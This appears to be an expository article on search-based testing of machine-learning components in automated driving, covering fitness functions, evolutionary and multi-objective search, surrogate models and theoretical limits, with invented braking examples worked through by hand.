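# Search-based testing and tuning of systems with machine-learning components

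## Learning-enabled systems and search-based testing

Search-based testing is a way of finding failures in software. An engineer defines a score that measures how close a test came to a failure. An algorithm then tries many tests and keeps altering the better ones to find one that makes the software fail. Programmers first used the method on ordinary code. Researchers now also use it on learning-enabled systems, which have at least one component that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In an automated car, this learned component is typically a neural network that finds pedestrians and other road users in camera images.

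Suppose a team trains a pedestrian detector only on images from clear weather, and it does well on the held-out test images. The team cannot tell from these results whether the detector will still report someone stepping off the kerb when a raindrop on the lens covers that part of the image. In the doctoral thesis *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) calls the drop a "known unknown" because engineers can describe what it looks like but cannot predict how it will affect the network. Whether the detector's output changes depends on the drop's size and position.

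In *Impact of Raindrops on Camera-Based Detection in Software-Defined Vehicles*, Luo, Xu and colleagues added synthetic drops of four shapes to rain-free road images and ran a common object detector, YOLOv7, on them. Tiny "microsphere" drops reduced detections the most. With these drops, the detector found 25% fewer vehicles by day and 36% fewer at night, and 73% fewer people by day and 97% fewer at night. These figures are relative to the detector's own count on the clean images, so they measure the change in its output, which is not quite the same as how many real pedestrians it missed. Luo and colleagues had to use synthetic rain because they knew of only 53 rainy records among the 3,000 in their driving dataset.

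### Why ordinary testing falls short

Engineers can test a hand-written braking routine against a specification, such as a rule that the car must brake when an obstacle is closer than a certain distance. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers train a network to recognise one. Briand (2021), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes the behaviour of such components as "not specified or coded but driven by training data". The training images take the place of a specification, so if none of them shows rain, the network has no example of what to do in it.

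Testers use the branches in hand-written code to judge whether they have tested it enough. Tests that run every branch have at least touched every case the programmer thought to distinguish. A typical image network, however, applies the same layers of arithmetic to every picture, so no line of its code represents a case such as a person behind a raindrop. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) compared traditional and machine-learning testing point by point in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. They listed code coverage as the measure of adequacy for traditional testing and "unknown" for machine learning. They also noted that the fault may lie in the data rather than the code.

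There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) described simulated driving scenes using 32 attributes, including road type, vehicle speed and weather. Simulating just over 700 scenes took about 350 hours, or roughly half an hour each. If every attribute had only two values and all combinations were allowed, there would be about 4.3 billion scenes, and simulating them one after another would take nearly 250,000 years. Real attributes often have more than two values, and some, such as a raindrop's position and radius, vary continuously.

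After each test, a rule, program or person, called the test oracle, has to decide whether the system behaved correctly. A few lines of code can check a sorted list, but a pedestrian detector usually needs a person to draw boxes on each image. Zhang and colleagues report that companies usually outsource this labelling. An algorithm that produces thousands of new images would need thousands of new labels. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the usual definition of the oracle problem as cases in which checking a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible.

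### Metamorphic relations

Testers can partly get around the oracle problem by checking two outputs against each other. A metamorphic relation is a rule that the outputs for two related inputs must satisfy. In the textbook example, a tester may not know the sine of 0.7 but knows that it must equal the sine of π − 0.7, so a program that returns clearly different values for the two has a bug.

For the raindrop, in Langford's notation, let x be a clear image and let T(g, x) be the same image with a simulated drop on it, where g gives the drop's position, radius and blur. The relation requires the detector to report the same people in T(g, x) as in x. A computer can check this for any number of drops without anyone labeling a new image. Luo and colleagues did this kind of check when they used the detector's own output on clean images for comparison.

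The relation can both miss real failures and report false ones. A detector that misses the pedestrian in both images satisfies it. Some drops hide the person completely, so that nobody looking at the same picture could do better, and a miss there is a fault of the test, not the network. A metamorphic relation is useful only to the extent that its transformation produces valid inputs, meaning inputs that could occur in the system's intended use and for which the right behaviour is defined. Zhang and colleagues describe false alarms as rare among the bugs that traditional testing reports but prevalent among those from machine-learning testing, and they attribute this to unreliable oracles.

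### Origins of the field

In 1976 Webb Miller and David Spooner published a method that treats the generation of floating-point test data as a numerical optimisation problem. Suppose, for example, that a program runs a faulty line only when an account balance is exactly 1,000. Random balances will almost never trigger it, but an algorithm that reduces the distance between the balance and 1,000 step by step will soon reach it. This distance is a fitness function, a score for how close a candidate test comes to what the tester wants. In 1992 S. Xanthakis and colleagues applied genetic algorithms to software testing.

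Search-based software engineering states an engineering task as an optimisation problem and applies a metaheuristic, a general search strategy that assumes little about the problem, such as a genetic algorithm, simulated annealing or tabu search. Harman and Jones (2001) named the field in *Search-based software engineering* and argued that this approach suits software engineering as a whole. In *Search-Based Software Engineering in the Landscape of AI Foundation Models*, Sartaj and Ali (2025) explain that the engineer chooses an encoding for candidate solutions, a fitness function, and the operators that turn old candidates into new ones (mutation and recombination in an evolutionary algorithm). They report applications from requirements through to maintenance.

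Search-based testing does not require the software under test to have readable code. The algorithm only needs to run a test and get a score back, so the method carries over to neural networks, while branch coverage does not. The difficulty then is defining the score. In the bank example, the distance to 1,000 leads the search straight to the fault, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a harmless raindrop and a harmful one.

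### Cheng's programme for learning-enabled systems

The field has had its own symposium since 2009. Betty Cheng of Michigan State University, who had supervised Langford's thesis, gave a keynote there in December 2023 titled *Search-Based Software Engineering for Learning-Enabled Self-Adaptive Systems*. She called for engineers to develop, verify and maintain learning-enabled systems as rigorously as other software. She called this programme SBSE4LES and focused it on uncertainty that the training data do not cover.

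Her first source of uncertainty is the physical environment. If something covers the lane markings or the camera, the lane-keeping function can fail badly. The second is the cyber environment, where a loaded network can delay responses and an attacker can interfere. The third is the components themselves. A self-adaptive system rearranges its components while it runs, and components that worked before may then interact in unwanted ways. The raindrop and the roads, weather and traffic in Ul Haq and colleagues' scenes all belong to the physical environment. An algorithm that varies only such things cannot reveal much about network delays or bad interactions after reconfiguration.

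The keynote sets out an agenda, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Search is also only one of several tools in this work. Earlier the same year, Cheng (2023) presented much the same body of projects to SEAMS, a conference on self-adaptive systems, as a "software engineering, model-based approach", without including search in the label. Langford's thesis also combines methods, using evolutionary search to find damaging conditions and then formal models of the system's goals and run-time monitors that switch a rover to a safer mode when its detector can no longer handle the conditions.

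### Testing, verification, falsification and assurance

Authors in this area use these four words loosely. Langford, for one, writes that engineers verify a network by evaluating it on separate test data, which in stricter usage is testing. The differences matter because each word promises something else about the raindrop. Take a requirement with a "for all" in it:

*For every drop g in a set G, the detector finds the pedestrian in T(g, x).*

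Testing means running the detector on some drops and comparing what it does with what it should do. Testing can find faults or estimate how often the detector fails.

Falsification is the narrower task of finding a single g in G for which the requirement is false. One such g is enough to refute the requirement, provided it is a valid input. Most search-based testing for safety is falsification, and failing to find such a g does not prove the requirement.

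Verification, in the strict sense, means proving that the requirement holds for every g in G, including the drops nobody tried. According to Zhang and colleagues, verification usually needs access to the model's internals and scales poorly, while testing scales but is never complete. The provable statements about networks also tend to be modest. A common one is that no change to an image below some size δ alters the network's answer. A raindrop changes the pixels under it a great deal, so a proof for small δ does not cover it. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) go further in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, arguing that existing work cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems.

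Assurance is the broadest of the four. Langford defines its purpose as giving stakeholders a level of confidence that a system conforms to its requirements. Engineers present the grounds for that confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument made of claims and the evidence for them. A claim might be that the car behaves safely in rain. The evidence could include simulator tests, a proof about the braking logic, and a monitor that slows the car when the lens is wet. A car can therefore have a good assurance case even if its detector has known failures, as long as another part of the system handles them. The failures a search finds are evidence for or against a claim, but someone still has to make the argument.

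### Component testing and system testing in simulation

A tester can test the effect of the raindrop on the detector alone or on the whole car. In component testing, the tester feeds inputs to the learned component and examines its outputs, which don't affect the next input. In system testing in simulation, the whole system drives through a simulated world, and each action changes the next camera image. Ul Haq and colleagues call these offline and online testing, respectively. Zhang and colleagues, however, use "online" for checks on a deployed model, including trials with real users.

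Ul Haq and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of test agree. Their subjects were three publicly available networks that steer a car directly from camera images. The component test gave each network a recorded or simulated sequence of n images, each with a correct steering angle θᵢ, and computed the mean absolute error of the network's predictions θ̂ᵢ:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|

In the system test, the same network steered a car in a commercial simulator, and the researchers looked for violations of safety requirements. Every large prediction error in the component test corresponded to a severe violation in the simulator, but many drives ended in a violation even though the component test had shown no large error.

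Feedback explains why the two tests can disagree. In the component test, a slight error to the left in one image does not affect the next, which still shows the road from the correct position. In the simulator, the car moves left, so the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong position, and small errors add up. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found that wherever the two tests disagreed, the component test gave the more optimistic result.

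Component tests need far fewer resources than system tests, so the researchers also looked for conditions under which component tests could replace them. They found none under which the two kinds of test agreed with a probability above 71%. For networks that steer directly, this is strong evidence that good component results do not establish safety on the road.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain of sensing, perception, planning and control modules, with the pedestrian detector in the perception module. A later module may compensate for an error in an earlier one. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a single image but the planner has stored her position, the car may still stop. Component tests of a modular car can therefore also be too pessimistic, which never happened in the steering experiments. A claim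 about collisions needs a test of the whole system, and even then the result is about a simulated car on a simulated road.

### What a search should be compared with

Papers in this field often report that a new method found more failures than some alternative, and the value of that result depends on the alternative. The usual baseline is random search, which draws tests at random from the same input space. This comparison is necessary because it shows what unguided testing would find within the same evaluation budget (the number of tests, simulations or hours that a method may use). How hard random search is to beat depends on how common failures are. If one raindrop in ten defeats the detector, twenty random drops will include a harmful one about 88% of the time, so a clever algorithm can improve on random search only slightly. If one in ten thousand does, twenty random drops will almost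 always find nothing.

A comparison with another search algorithm, unlike one with random search, tests whether this particular form of guidance is better than an alternative. It is informative only if both methods get the same budget, input space and oracle. Langford reports that his technique outperformed both random and greedy methods on image networks under several adverse conditions.

Neither of them shows whether a manufacturer should buy the tool. Manufacturers employ people who have seen cameras fail and who would put rain, low sun and dirt on the list before any algorithm ran, so they do not draw their tests at random. Langford argues that choosing data by hand is expensive and open to cognitive bias. That may well be right, and it is a reason to expect an advantage over human testers, but only a study that includes human testers can measure one. Even in his own experiments, a person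 chose to study the raindrop and decided that its position, radius and blur were what mattered, and the algorithm searched within those choices. A fair comparison with manual testing would have to count those hours of preparation as part of the time the search takes.

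## How an evolutionary search finds a failure

An evolutionary algorithm works on a small set of candidate tests, called the population. It runs and scores each candidate, drops the worse ones and makes new candidates from the rest. Each round is called a generation.

Sorokin (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, defines the problem as a tuple P = (S, D, F, O). S is the system under test. The search domain D ⊆ ℝⁿ contains all the tests the algorithm may try, each a list of n numbers. The fitness function F: D → ℝᵐ gives every test m scores, and the oracle O: ℝᵐ → {0, 1} turns those scores into a pass or a fail. Because the oracle uses only the scores, misbehaviour that no score measures cannot count as a failure, even if it would be obvious to anyone watching the simulation.

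### A worked example

This example is invented and simple enough to check by hand. A car drives towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. Its speed v lies between 5 and 20 metres per second, and the fog level f runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense). The car needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop. The first term is the distance it covers in the half second before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance at a deceleration of 6 m/s². The camera detects the pedestrian at 50 − 30f metres. The fitness is the margin between the two distances:

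margin(v, f) = (50 − 30f) − (0.5v + v²/12)

A negative margin means a collision, so the algorithm minimises the margin. In real testing a simulator run would produce this number.

The encoding is the pair (v, f). Suppose the algorithm starts with four random pairs and scores them:

| Speed v (m/s) | Fog f | Detection distance (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 44 | 13.3 | 30.7 |
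| 15 | 0.5 | 35 | 26.25 | 8.75 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 47 | 36 | 11 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 23 | 18 | 5 |

The car stops in time in all four scenes. Selection keeps the two with the lowest margins, (12, 0.9) and (15, 0.5). Crossover then combines the speed from the second with the fog from the first to give (15, 0.9), which has a margin of −3.25, a collision. The opposite exchange gives (12, 0.5), whose margin of 17 is higher than either parent's, so the next selection will drop it. Crossover helps when two parents are dangerous for different reasons, as here, where one had dense fog and the other high speed.

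Mutation makes small random changes to a candidate. Raising the speed of (12, 0.9) by 2 m/s gives a margin of −0.33, so mutation alone could also have found a collision. A search needs mutation because this kind of crossover only rearranges values that the population already contains. Crossing these four scenes can never produce a speed above 18 m/s or a fog level above 0.9.

The algorithm used six tests, counting both children. About 18% of the scenes in this domain are collisions, so six random draws would include at least one about 69% of the time. The example is too easy to need an evolutionary algorithm. On harder problems, the loop needs a score that falls gradually as tests get closer to a failure.

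### The same steps on a real braking system

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, applied the loop to an industrial emergency braking system in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Four of their nine variables (precipitation, fog, road shape and visibility) take values from fixed lists. The other five are continuous: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, walking direction and two starting coordinates. The four fixed-list variables alone allow 11,242 combinations, and a simulation takes 1.2 minutes on average.

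The values in a scene also constrain one another. If there is no fog, for instance, visibility must be at its maximum of 300 metres. Plain crossover could combine one parent's lack of fog with another's ten-metre visibility and produce an impossible scene. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues therefore cross only the continuous values, and they pair parents with the same road shape where they can, because the permitted pedestrian positions depend on the road. When mutation changes the fog, the algorithm redraws the visibility from the values that fit. Mutation shifts continuous values by a small random amount and caps them at the limits of their ranges.

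Their first generation is also only partly random. They choose the listed values so that the scenes cover as many pairs of settings as possible, such as heavy rain with a tight curve, and they spread the continuous values far apart. A population that starts in one small part of the domain may stay there, because small mutations around a harmless local optimum all lead back to it.

Strict selection makes this worse, so many algorithms use tournaments. In a binary tournament, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one, so a middling candidate can survive if it is drawn with a worse one. Enki, the tool Langford built for his raindrop experiments, also selects by tournament. It encodes each property of a drop as a number from 0 to 1. For example, a small drop in the centre of the image could be (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02), where the numbers give its horizontal position, vertical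 position, radius and blur. Single-point crossover joins the beginning of one such list to the end of another. Each number then has a 14% chance of mutating, by at most 20%.

When a search should stop depends on what the tester wants. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) distinguishes searches for the first failure, for as many failures as possible and for the most severe ones. In the invented example, a search for the first failure can stop at (15, 0.9), where the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A search for the most severe one should continue to (20, 1), where the impact speed is about 60 km/h. The algorithm usually cannot verify that it has found the worst case, so it stops when the evaluation budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

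### Building the fitness function

An image classifier has no obvious counterpart to a braking distance, so *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) computes a gradual score from the classifier's confidence values. The score is the confidence in the correct class minus the highest confidence in any other class. If a network gives an image of a 3 a confidence of 0.55 for "3" and 0.40 for "8", the score is 0.15. A mutated image that scores 0.01 still passes but is much closer to failing, and a negative score means a wrong answer.

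Driving tests can be scored with physical measurements. For lane keeping, Zohdinasab and colleagues use the lowest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the lane's width and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car that stays perfectly centred scores 1.75. They locate the car by its centre of mass, so the score turns negative only when more than half the car is outside the lane. A car 1.8 metres wide already touches the line at a score of 0.9, so a tester who counts that as a failure needs a higher threshold.

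For collisions, the simplest score is the minimum distance between the car and the other road user. Another common score is time to collision, the time until impact if both keep their present speed and path. The two can rank the danger of scenes differently. A car 5 metres from an obstacle and closing at 1 m/s is in more danger by distance than a car 20 metres away and closing at 10 m/s, but in less danger by time to collision, because it has five seconds left rather than two.

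Scoring tests by distance alone can also favour correct behaviour. Sorokin tested a parking system that must keep at least 0.8 metres from pedestrians and other objects while the car is moving. If a pedestrian walked up to a car that had stopped properly, the small distance would make the test score well. Sorokin's second score, the car's speed at the moment of smallest distance, removes such cases.

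Some scores are correct but give the search no direction. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues use the car's speed at impact as one of their scores and set it to −1 if there is no impact. A miss by ten centimetres therefore scores the same as a miss by ten metres. Used alone, this score would leave the algorithm searching at random until it found a collision by chance, but they combine it with a distance that varies between scenes without a collision.

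A score that varies smoothly but can lead the search to scenes that are not failures is worse. Suppose the engineer in the invented example minimised the detection distance, reasonably thinking that late detection is dangerous. The best possible score is 20 metres, reached in the densest fog at any speed. A car doing 10 m/s in that fog needs only 13.3 metres to stop, so the algorithm can reach the optimum with a safe scene. Selection will never favour a higher speed, because the score does not depend on speed.

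When a failure requires several events in order, engineers can build the score in stages. *Testing Cyber Physical Systems via Evolutionary Algorithms and Machine Learning* (Nejati, 2019) describes such a score for cars in which several driver-assistance features compete for the brakes and a set of rules decides between them. The score is above 2 if the test never triggers the rule under examination. It falls to between 1 and 2 once the test triggers the rule, and to between 0 and 1 once the rule overrides a feature in an unsafe way. It reaches 0 when the car also violates the safety requirement. A test that only triggers the rule therefore counts as progress, even if the car is nowhere near a crash.

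Engineers can also add terms of their own. ATheNA, a framework by Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, computes

f = p·f_a + (1 − p)·f_m

where f_a comes automatically from a formal requirement, f_m is a function written by an engineer, and p, between 0 and 1, sets their weights. In their example, a car must stay below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds, so f_a is positive while the car obeys the limit and negative once it exceeds it. For f_m they suggest the average braking minus the average throttle, since an engineer knows that a car goes fastest with the throttle open and the brake released.

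With the extra term, a negative score does not always mean a failure. Suppose a drive has a top speed of 110 mph, no braking and an average throttle of 90%. Measured in miles per hour, f_a is 10 and f_m is −90, so with p = 0.5 the combined score is −40, although the car never broke the limit. The combined score is useful for guiding the search, but the oracle should judge the test by f_a alone. Formica and colleagues also warn that hand-written terms are biased and can concentrate the search on areas without failures. If an engineer in the braking example added a strong reward for fog, the search would be unlikely to reach (20, 0.25), where a fast car hits the pedestrian in light fog (margin −0.83).

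### Several objectives

An engineer who adds scores together has to choose weights before seeing any results. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, keeps the scores separate and compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

Suppose the tester in the braking example also wants to minimise the fog level, because drivers meet light fog more often than dense fog. Of the four original scenes, (18, 0.1) dominates (10, 0.2), since it has less fog and a smaller margin. The other three form the front, because among them a scene with less fog always has a larger margin. In non-dominated sorting, NSGA-II ranks the front first, removes it, finds the front of what is left, and repeats this until every candidate has a rank.

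If the best-ranked candidates do not all fit into the next generation, the algorithm gives priority to those with few close neighbours on the front and always keeps the candidates at its two ends. With room for only two scenes, it would keep (12, 0.9) and (18, 0.1). Crossing them can give (18, 0.9), which has a margin of −13, a far worse collision than the one in the first version of the search. The earlier selection dropped (18, 0.1) because its margin was 11, and so lost the highest speed in the population.

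Ben Abdessalem and colleagues have three objectives. They minimise the pedestrian's distance from the car's field of view, and they maximise both the speed at impact and the system's certainty that the object is a pedestrian. They maximise certainty because they are looking for cases in which the system recognises the person and the car still hits them at more than 30 km/h. Finding cases in which the camera never recognises the pedestrian would require a different search.

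A test can be on the Pareto front without being a failure. In the invented example, the fastest car in clear air, (20, 0), stops 6.7 metres short of the pedestrian, so the test passes. No scene without fog has a smaller margin, so nothing dominates this one, and NSGA-II would keep it however long the search ran. Nejati raises the same objection to using Pareto fronts for testing. To address it, Sorokin's algorithm puts failing tests ahead of passing ones before comparing their ranks.

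### One objective per requirement

A car has to satisfy many requirements at once, such as staying in its lane, keeping its distance and obeying traffic lights. With this many objectives, few candidates dominate one another, so nearly the whole population can end up on the first front and the ranking no longer separates good tests from poor ones.

The alternative is to run a separate search for each requirement, but Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) explain in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* why this wastes time. If a team divides twelve hours equally among six requirements and the car cannot violate one of them, the two hours given to that requirement are lost, even though another requirement might have needed three.

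MOSA, an algorithm first written to cover the branches of ordinary code, runs one search for all the requirements. For each requirement that no test has yet violated, MOSA favours the candidate that comes closest to violating it. Once a test violates a requirement, MOSA stores the test in an archive and stops targeting that requirement. FITEST, an extension of MOSA, also shrinks the population as fewer requirements remain.

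The result is a set of tests, each of which may violate a different requirement. This suits driving, because some failures exclude each other. In Nejati's example, a car that has already hit the vehicle in front cannot go on to break the speed limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a stricter criterion, counting a scene as critical only if it violates every requirement in the set. It still measures each violation separately, for instance by the share of the route the car completes. Such scenes are worth finding where one fault can cause several violations, but a search for them alone would miss a scene in which the only violation is a collision.

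These algorithms receive a score only when a simulation ends, which makes it hard for them to choose changes during a drive, such as when the car in front brakes. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore add reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. At every time step, the program chooses a change to the weather or traffic based on which requirement is closest to being violated.

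### Novelty search

All the methods so far reward closeness to a known kind of failure. Novelty search instead rewards behaviour unlike anything in an archive of earlier results. Enki computes the novelty of a behaviour p as its mean distance to the k nearest behaviours p₁, …, p_k in the archive:

novelty(p) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖p − pᵢ‖

Langford sets k to 3. In an invented example, a behaviour is a single number, the detector's accuracy under a given raindrop, and the archive holds 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.40. A drop that gives an accuracy of 0.87 lies 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 from its three nearest neighbours, so its novelty is their mean, 0.02. A drop that gives 0.60 has a novelty of about 0.24 and will probably enter the archive. But a harmless drop that gives 0.99 has a novelty of about 0.11, much higher than the first drop's, only because no accuracy in the archive is that high.

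Enki's actual behaviour vectors are longer, with a score for each class of object, the share of the network's neurons that were active, and a record of which ones were active. The distance between two vectors depends only on how the network responded, not on what the drops looked like. Several drops with the same effect therefore can't all enter the archive, even if their shapes differ, but two nearly identical drops can if the network responds to them very differently.

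Langford states that the resulting tests need not be failures. They show the range of a network's behaviour under rain, which helps someone who wants to understand or retrain the network. A tester who needs the worst collision would do better with a score that measures collisions. Choosing what to record in the behaviour vector also matters as much as choosing a fitness function, because any difference the vector leaves out does not count towards novelty.

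### Filling a map of features

Illumination search, also called quality-diversity search, looks for a varied set of candidates that also score well on a measure of failure. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune proposed in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few features and divides their ranges into cells, and the algorithm looks for the candidate with the best failure score in each cell.

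In the braking example, the map could divide the scenes into slow and fast at 15 m/s, and into clear and foggy at f = 0.5. The four original scenes land in different cells, so the map keeps them all, including (18, 0.1), which the first version of the search dropped. A new candidate (15, 0.9) would replace (15, 0.5) in the fast and foggy cell because it has a lower margin. It would not compete with (18, 0.1), which remains available as a parent in the fast and clear cell. Mutations of that scene can lead to (20, 0.25), the collision in light fog.

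DeepHyperion, by Zohdinasab and colleagues, applies this to handwritten digits and to roads for a simulated car. It fills the map with a varied set of valid starting inputs, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates its input and scores the result. Every input in the map is equally likely to be picked, however dangerous it is. The new input takes its cell if the cell is empty or holds a less dangerous input. To keep the inputs realistic, the tool changes the curves that describe a digit or a road instead of single pixels, and it rejects roads that cross themselves.

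A developer can read the finished map and see, for example, that the car leaves its lane on roads with many turns but not on gentle ones. The map's usefulness depends on which features it uses and how well it measures them. Zohdinasab and colleagues had people label existing inputs to find features that matter, then looked for formulas to measure them. For the smoothness of handwritten digits, the correlation between their formula and the human ratings was only 0.05, so a developer would learn very little about smoothness from an axis based on that formula.

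### Learned models that steer the search

Simulations take up most of the time in system testing. Nejati reports that a search with about 500 simulations took eight hours. A surrogate model, a fast learned approximation that predicts a test's score, can replace some of these runs. In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues reviewed 14 papers. Eight used surrogates to compute fitness, and the others used them to choose where to generate new tests or which candidates to keep.

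A wrong prediction can hide a failure. Nejati's method reduces this risk by having the surrogate give an error margin with each prediction. Suppose the braking search keeps two scenes, and the second-best so far has a score of 8.75, where lower is better. If the surrogate predicts 20 ± 5 for a new scene, even the lowest value in that range, 15, is too high for the scene to be kept, so the algorithm skips the simulation. If it predicts 12 ± 5, the score could be as low as 7, so the algorithm simulates the scene. Every scene the search keeps has therefore been simulated, including any reported as a collision. The method can still miss a failure if the true score lies outside the error margin.

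Other tools use several surrogates. Some train an ensemble and run the simulator only when the models' predictions differ widely. According to *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023), SAMOTA first uses models of the whole domain to find promising tests for each requirement. It then groups these tests and trains a local model for each group to search that part of the domain more closely.

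Ben Abdessalem and colleagues instead use a learned model to narrow the search. After a few generations, their algorithm trains a decision tree on all the scenes simulated so far, each labelled as critical or not. The tree divides the domain by simple conditions, such as whether the pedestrian moves faster than 7.2 km/h. The next generations search only the regions in which more than half the scenes are critical, and then the algorithm builds a new tree. In one early tree, 21% of all scenes were critical, compared with 69% in the selected region. The same tree classed 636 scenes on other roads as safe, so the next round did not search for similar scenes, although 2% of the 636, roughly a dozen, were critical.

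Sorokin objects that a decision tree can only split the domain along lines parallel to its axes. In the braking example, collisions begin at the curve f = (50 − 0.5v − v²/12)/30. A tree might approximate the dangerous region as v > 15 and f > 0.6. That box includes (15.5, 0.65), where the car stops in time, and leaves out (20, 0.5), where it collides. Sorokin instead uses a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries, and draws new tests from inside the dangerous region it predicts. The tree's advantage is that an engineer can read its conditions and use them to look for the fault.

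### Two populations

A self-driving car might hit someone only when a difficult scene coincides with a particular error by the learned component. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) evolve driving scenes and component behaviours in separate populations. A behaviour could be the boxes a detector draws around objects in successive images. Each population has fewer variables than the combined problem, but a simulation needs one scene and one behaviour, so a scene's fitness depends on the behaviour it is paired with.

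As an example with invented numbers, suppose the braking car drives in clear air and the detector reports the pedestrian either immediately or one second late. At 10 m/s, the margin is 36.7 metres without the delay and 26.7 metres with it. At 18 m/s, the margins are 14 and −4 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian only when the higher speed and the delay are combined. If each candidate is scored by the lowest margin from its pairings, the speed of 18 m/s and the one-second delay both score −4 and are kept. If each is scored by its average margin, 18 m/s scores 5, which hides the collision.

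As the populations grow, testing every pair soon takes too many simulations. Two populations of 50 would need 2,500 per generation, so the algorithm pairs each candidate with only a few partners from the other population, such as the best ones and some random ones. A scene that is dangerous only with an unusual detector error may then get a poor score because it was never tested with that error.

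Sharifi and colleagues search for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, rather than the worst crash, because they want a monitor to use it to switch the car to a safer mode in time. Pedestrians in their simulator move partly at random, so the same combination can end safely in one run and badly in the next. The researchers therefore define the boundary by the probability of a violation. Because the search itself chooses how the detector behaves, a dangerous combination shows an error the car cannot tolerate in that scene, but someone still has to check whether the real detector ever makes that error.

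## What theory says a search can and cannot show

### How far random tests get

Suppose every random test fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Random search therefore finds at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and needs 1/p tests on average to find the first.

In the braking example, suppose the speed ranges from 8 to 18 m/s and the fog level from 0 to 1. The car hits the pedestrian in about 13% of this domain, so random search needs about 8 tests on average to find a collision. If the speed cannot exceed 13 m/s, collisions happen only above 12.8 m/s in the densest fog, which is about 0.04% of the smaller domain. The average then rises to about 2,300 tests, or roughly two days at 1.2 minutes per simulation. Even then, 2,300 random tests would find no collision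 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 7,000 tests.

A simple hill climber starts in the safest corner, at 8 m/s in clear air. It raises the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s up to the limit and then the fog in steps of 0.05, keeping each step because the margin falls every time. In both domains it reaches a collision on its 31st test. Random search needs about a quarter as many tests in the first domain and about 75 times as many in the second. Guided search is useful when failures are rare and the score falls as tests get closer to them.

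Published comparisons do not always test methods on rare failures. Adaptive random testing, for example, spreads its tests apart because failures usually lie in contiguous regions. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that the evidence for it came from simulations or from case studies with unreasonably high failure rates. Guidance also takes time, which Böhme and Paul account for when they compare systematic and random testing in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*. A method that doubles the time per test has to halve the number of tests needed just to match the original total time. Choosing the next mutation takes almost no time compared with a one-minute simulation, but writing a good fitness function may take an engineer days.

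### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search algorithm beats any other, even random search, on average over all possible problems. The proof assumes that the set of tests is finite, that the algorithms never repeat a test, and that every possible way of assigning scores to the tests is equally likely. Any two algorithms are then equally likely to produce any given sequence of scores after the same number of tests.

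For example, if three scenes A, B and C can each pass or fail, there are eight possible systems. One algorithm tests A and then B. Another tests A, then C if A passed or B if A failed. Both find a failure on the first test for four of the eight systems, and within two tests for six. The second algorithm uses the result for A to choose its next test, but this gives it no advantage here because that result carries no information about B or C.

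The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out guided search doing better than random search on real systems. It requires every reshuffling of the scores among the scenes to be equally likely, including one that puts the worst collision at 8 m/s in clear air. With a real car, they are not equally likely. Raising the speed from 15 to 15.1 m/s lengthens the stopping distance by 30 centimetres, so the score of one scene helps to predict its neighbours' scores.

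Theory implies that any advantage of a search algorithm must come from a regularity that the algorithm exploits. Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, likewise writes that one can say very little about a heuristic without assumptions about the problem. There are good grounds for assuming a regularity in stopping distance. The grounds are weaker for a neural network's response to a raindrop, because a small change in the image can flip the network's answer. Only experiments can show how well the score guides the search in that case.

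### What runtime analysis has proved

Runtime analysis is the study of how the number of tests an algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem. Arcuri's thesis applies it to the triangle problem, a short program that decides whether three integers can be the side lengths of a triangle and, if so, which kind. Each integer has n possible values, half of them positive. The hardest branch to reach is for equilateral triangles, which need three equal positive numbers. Only n/2 of the n³ inputs qualify, so a random input reaches the branch with probability p = 1/(2n²), and random search needs 2n² tests on average, or two million for n = 1,000.

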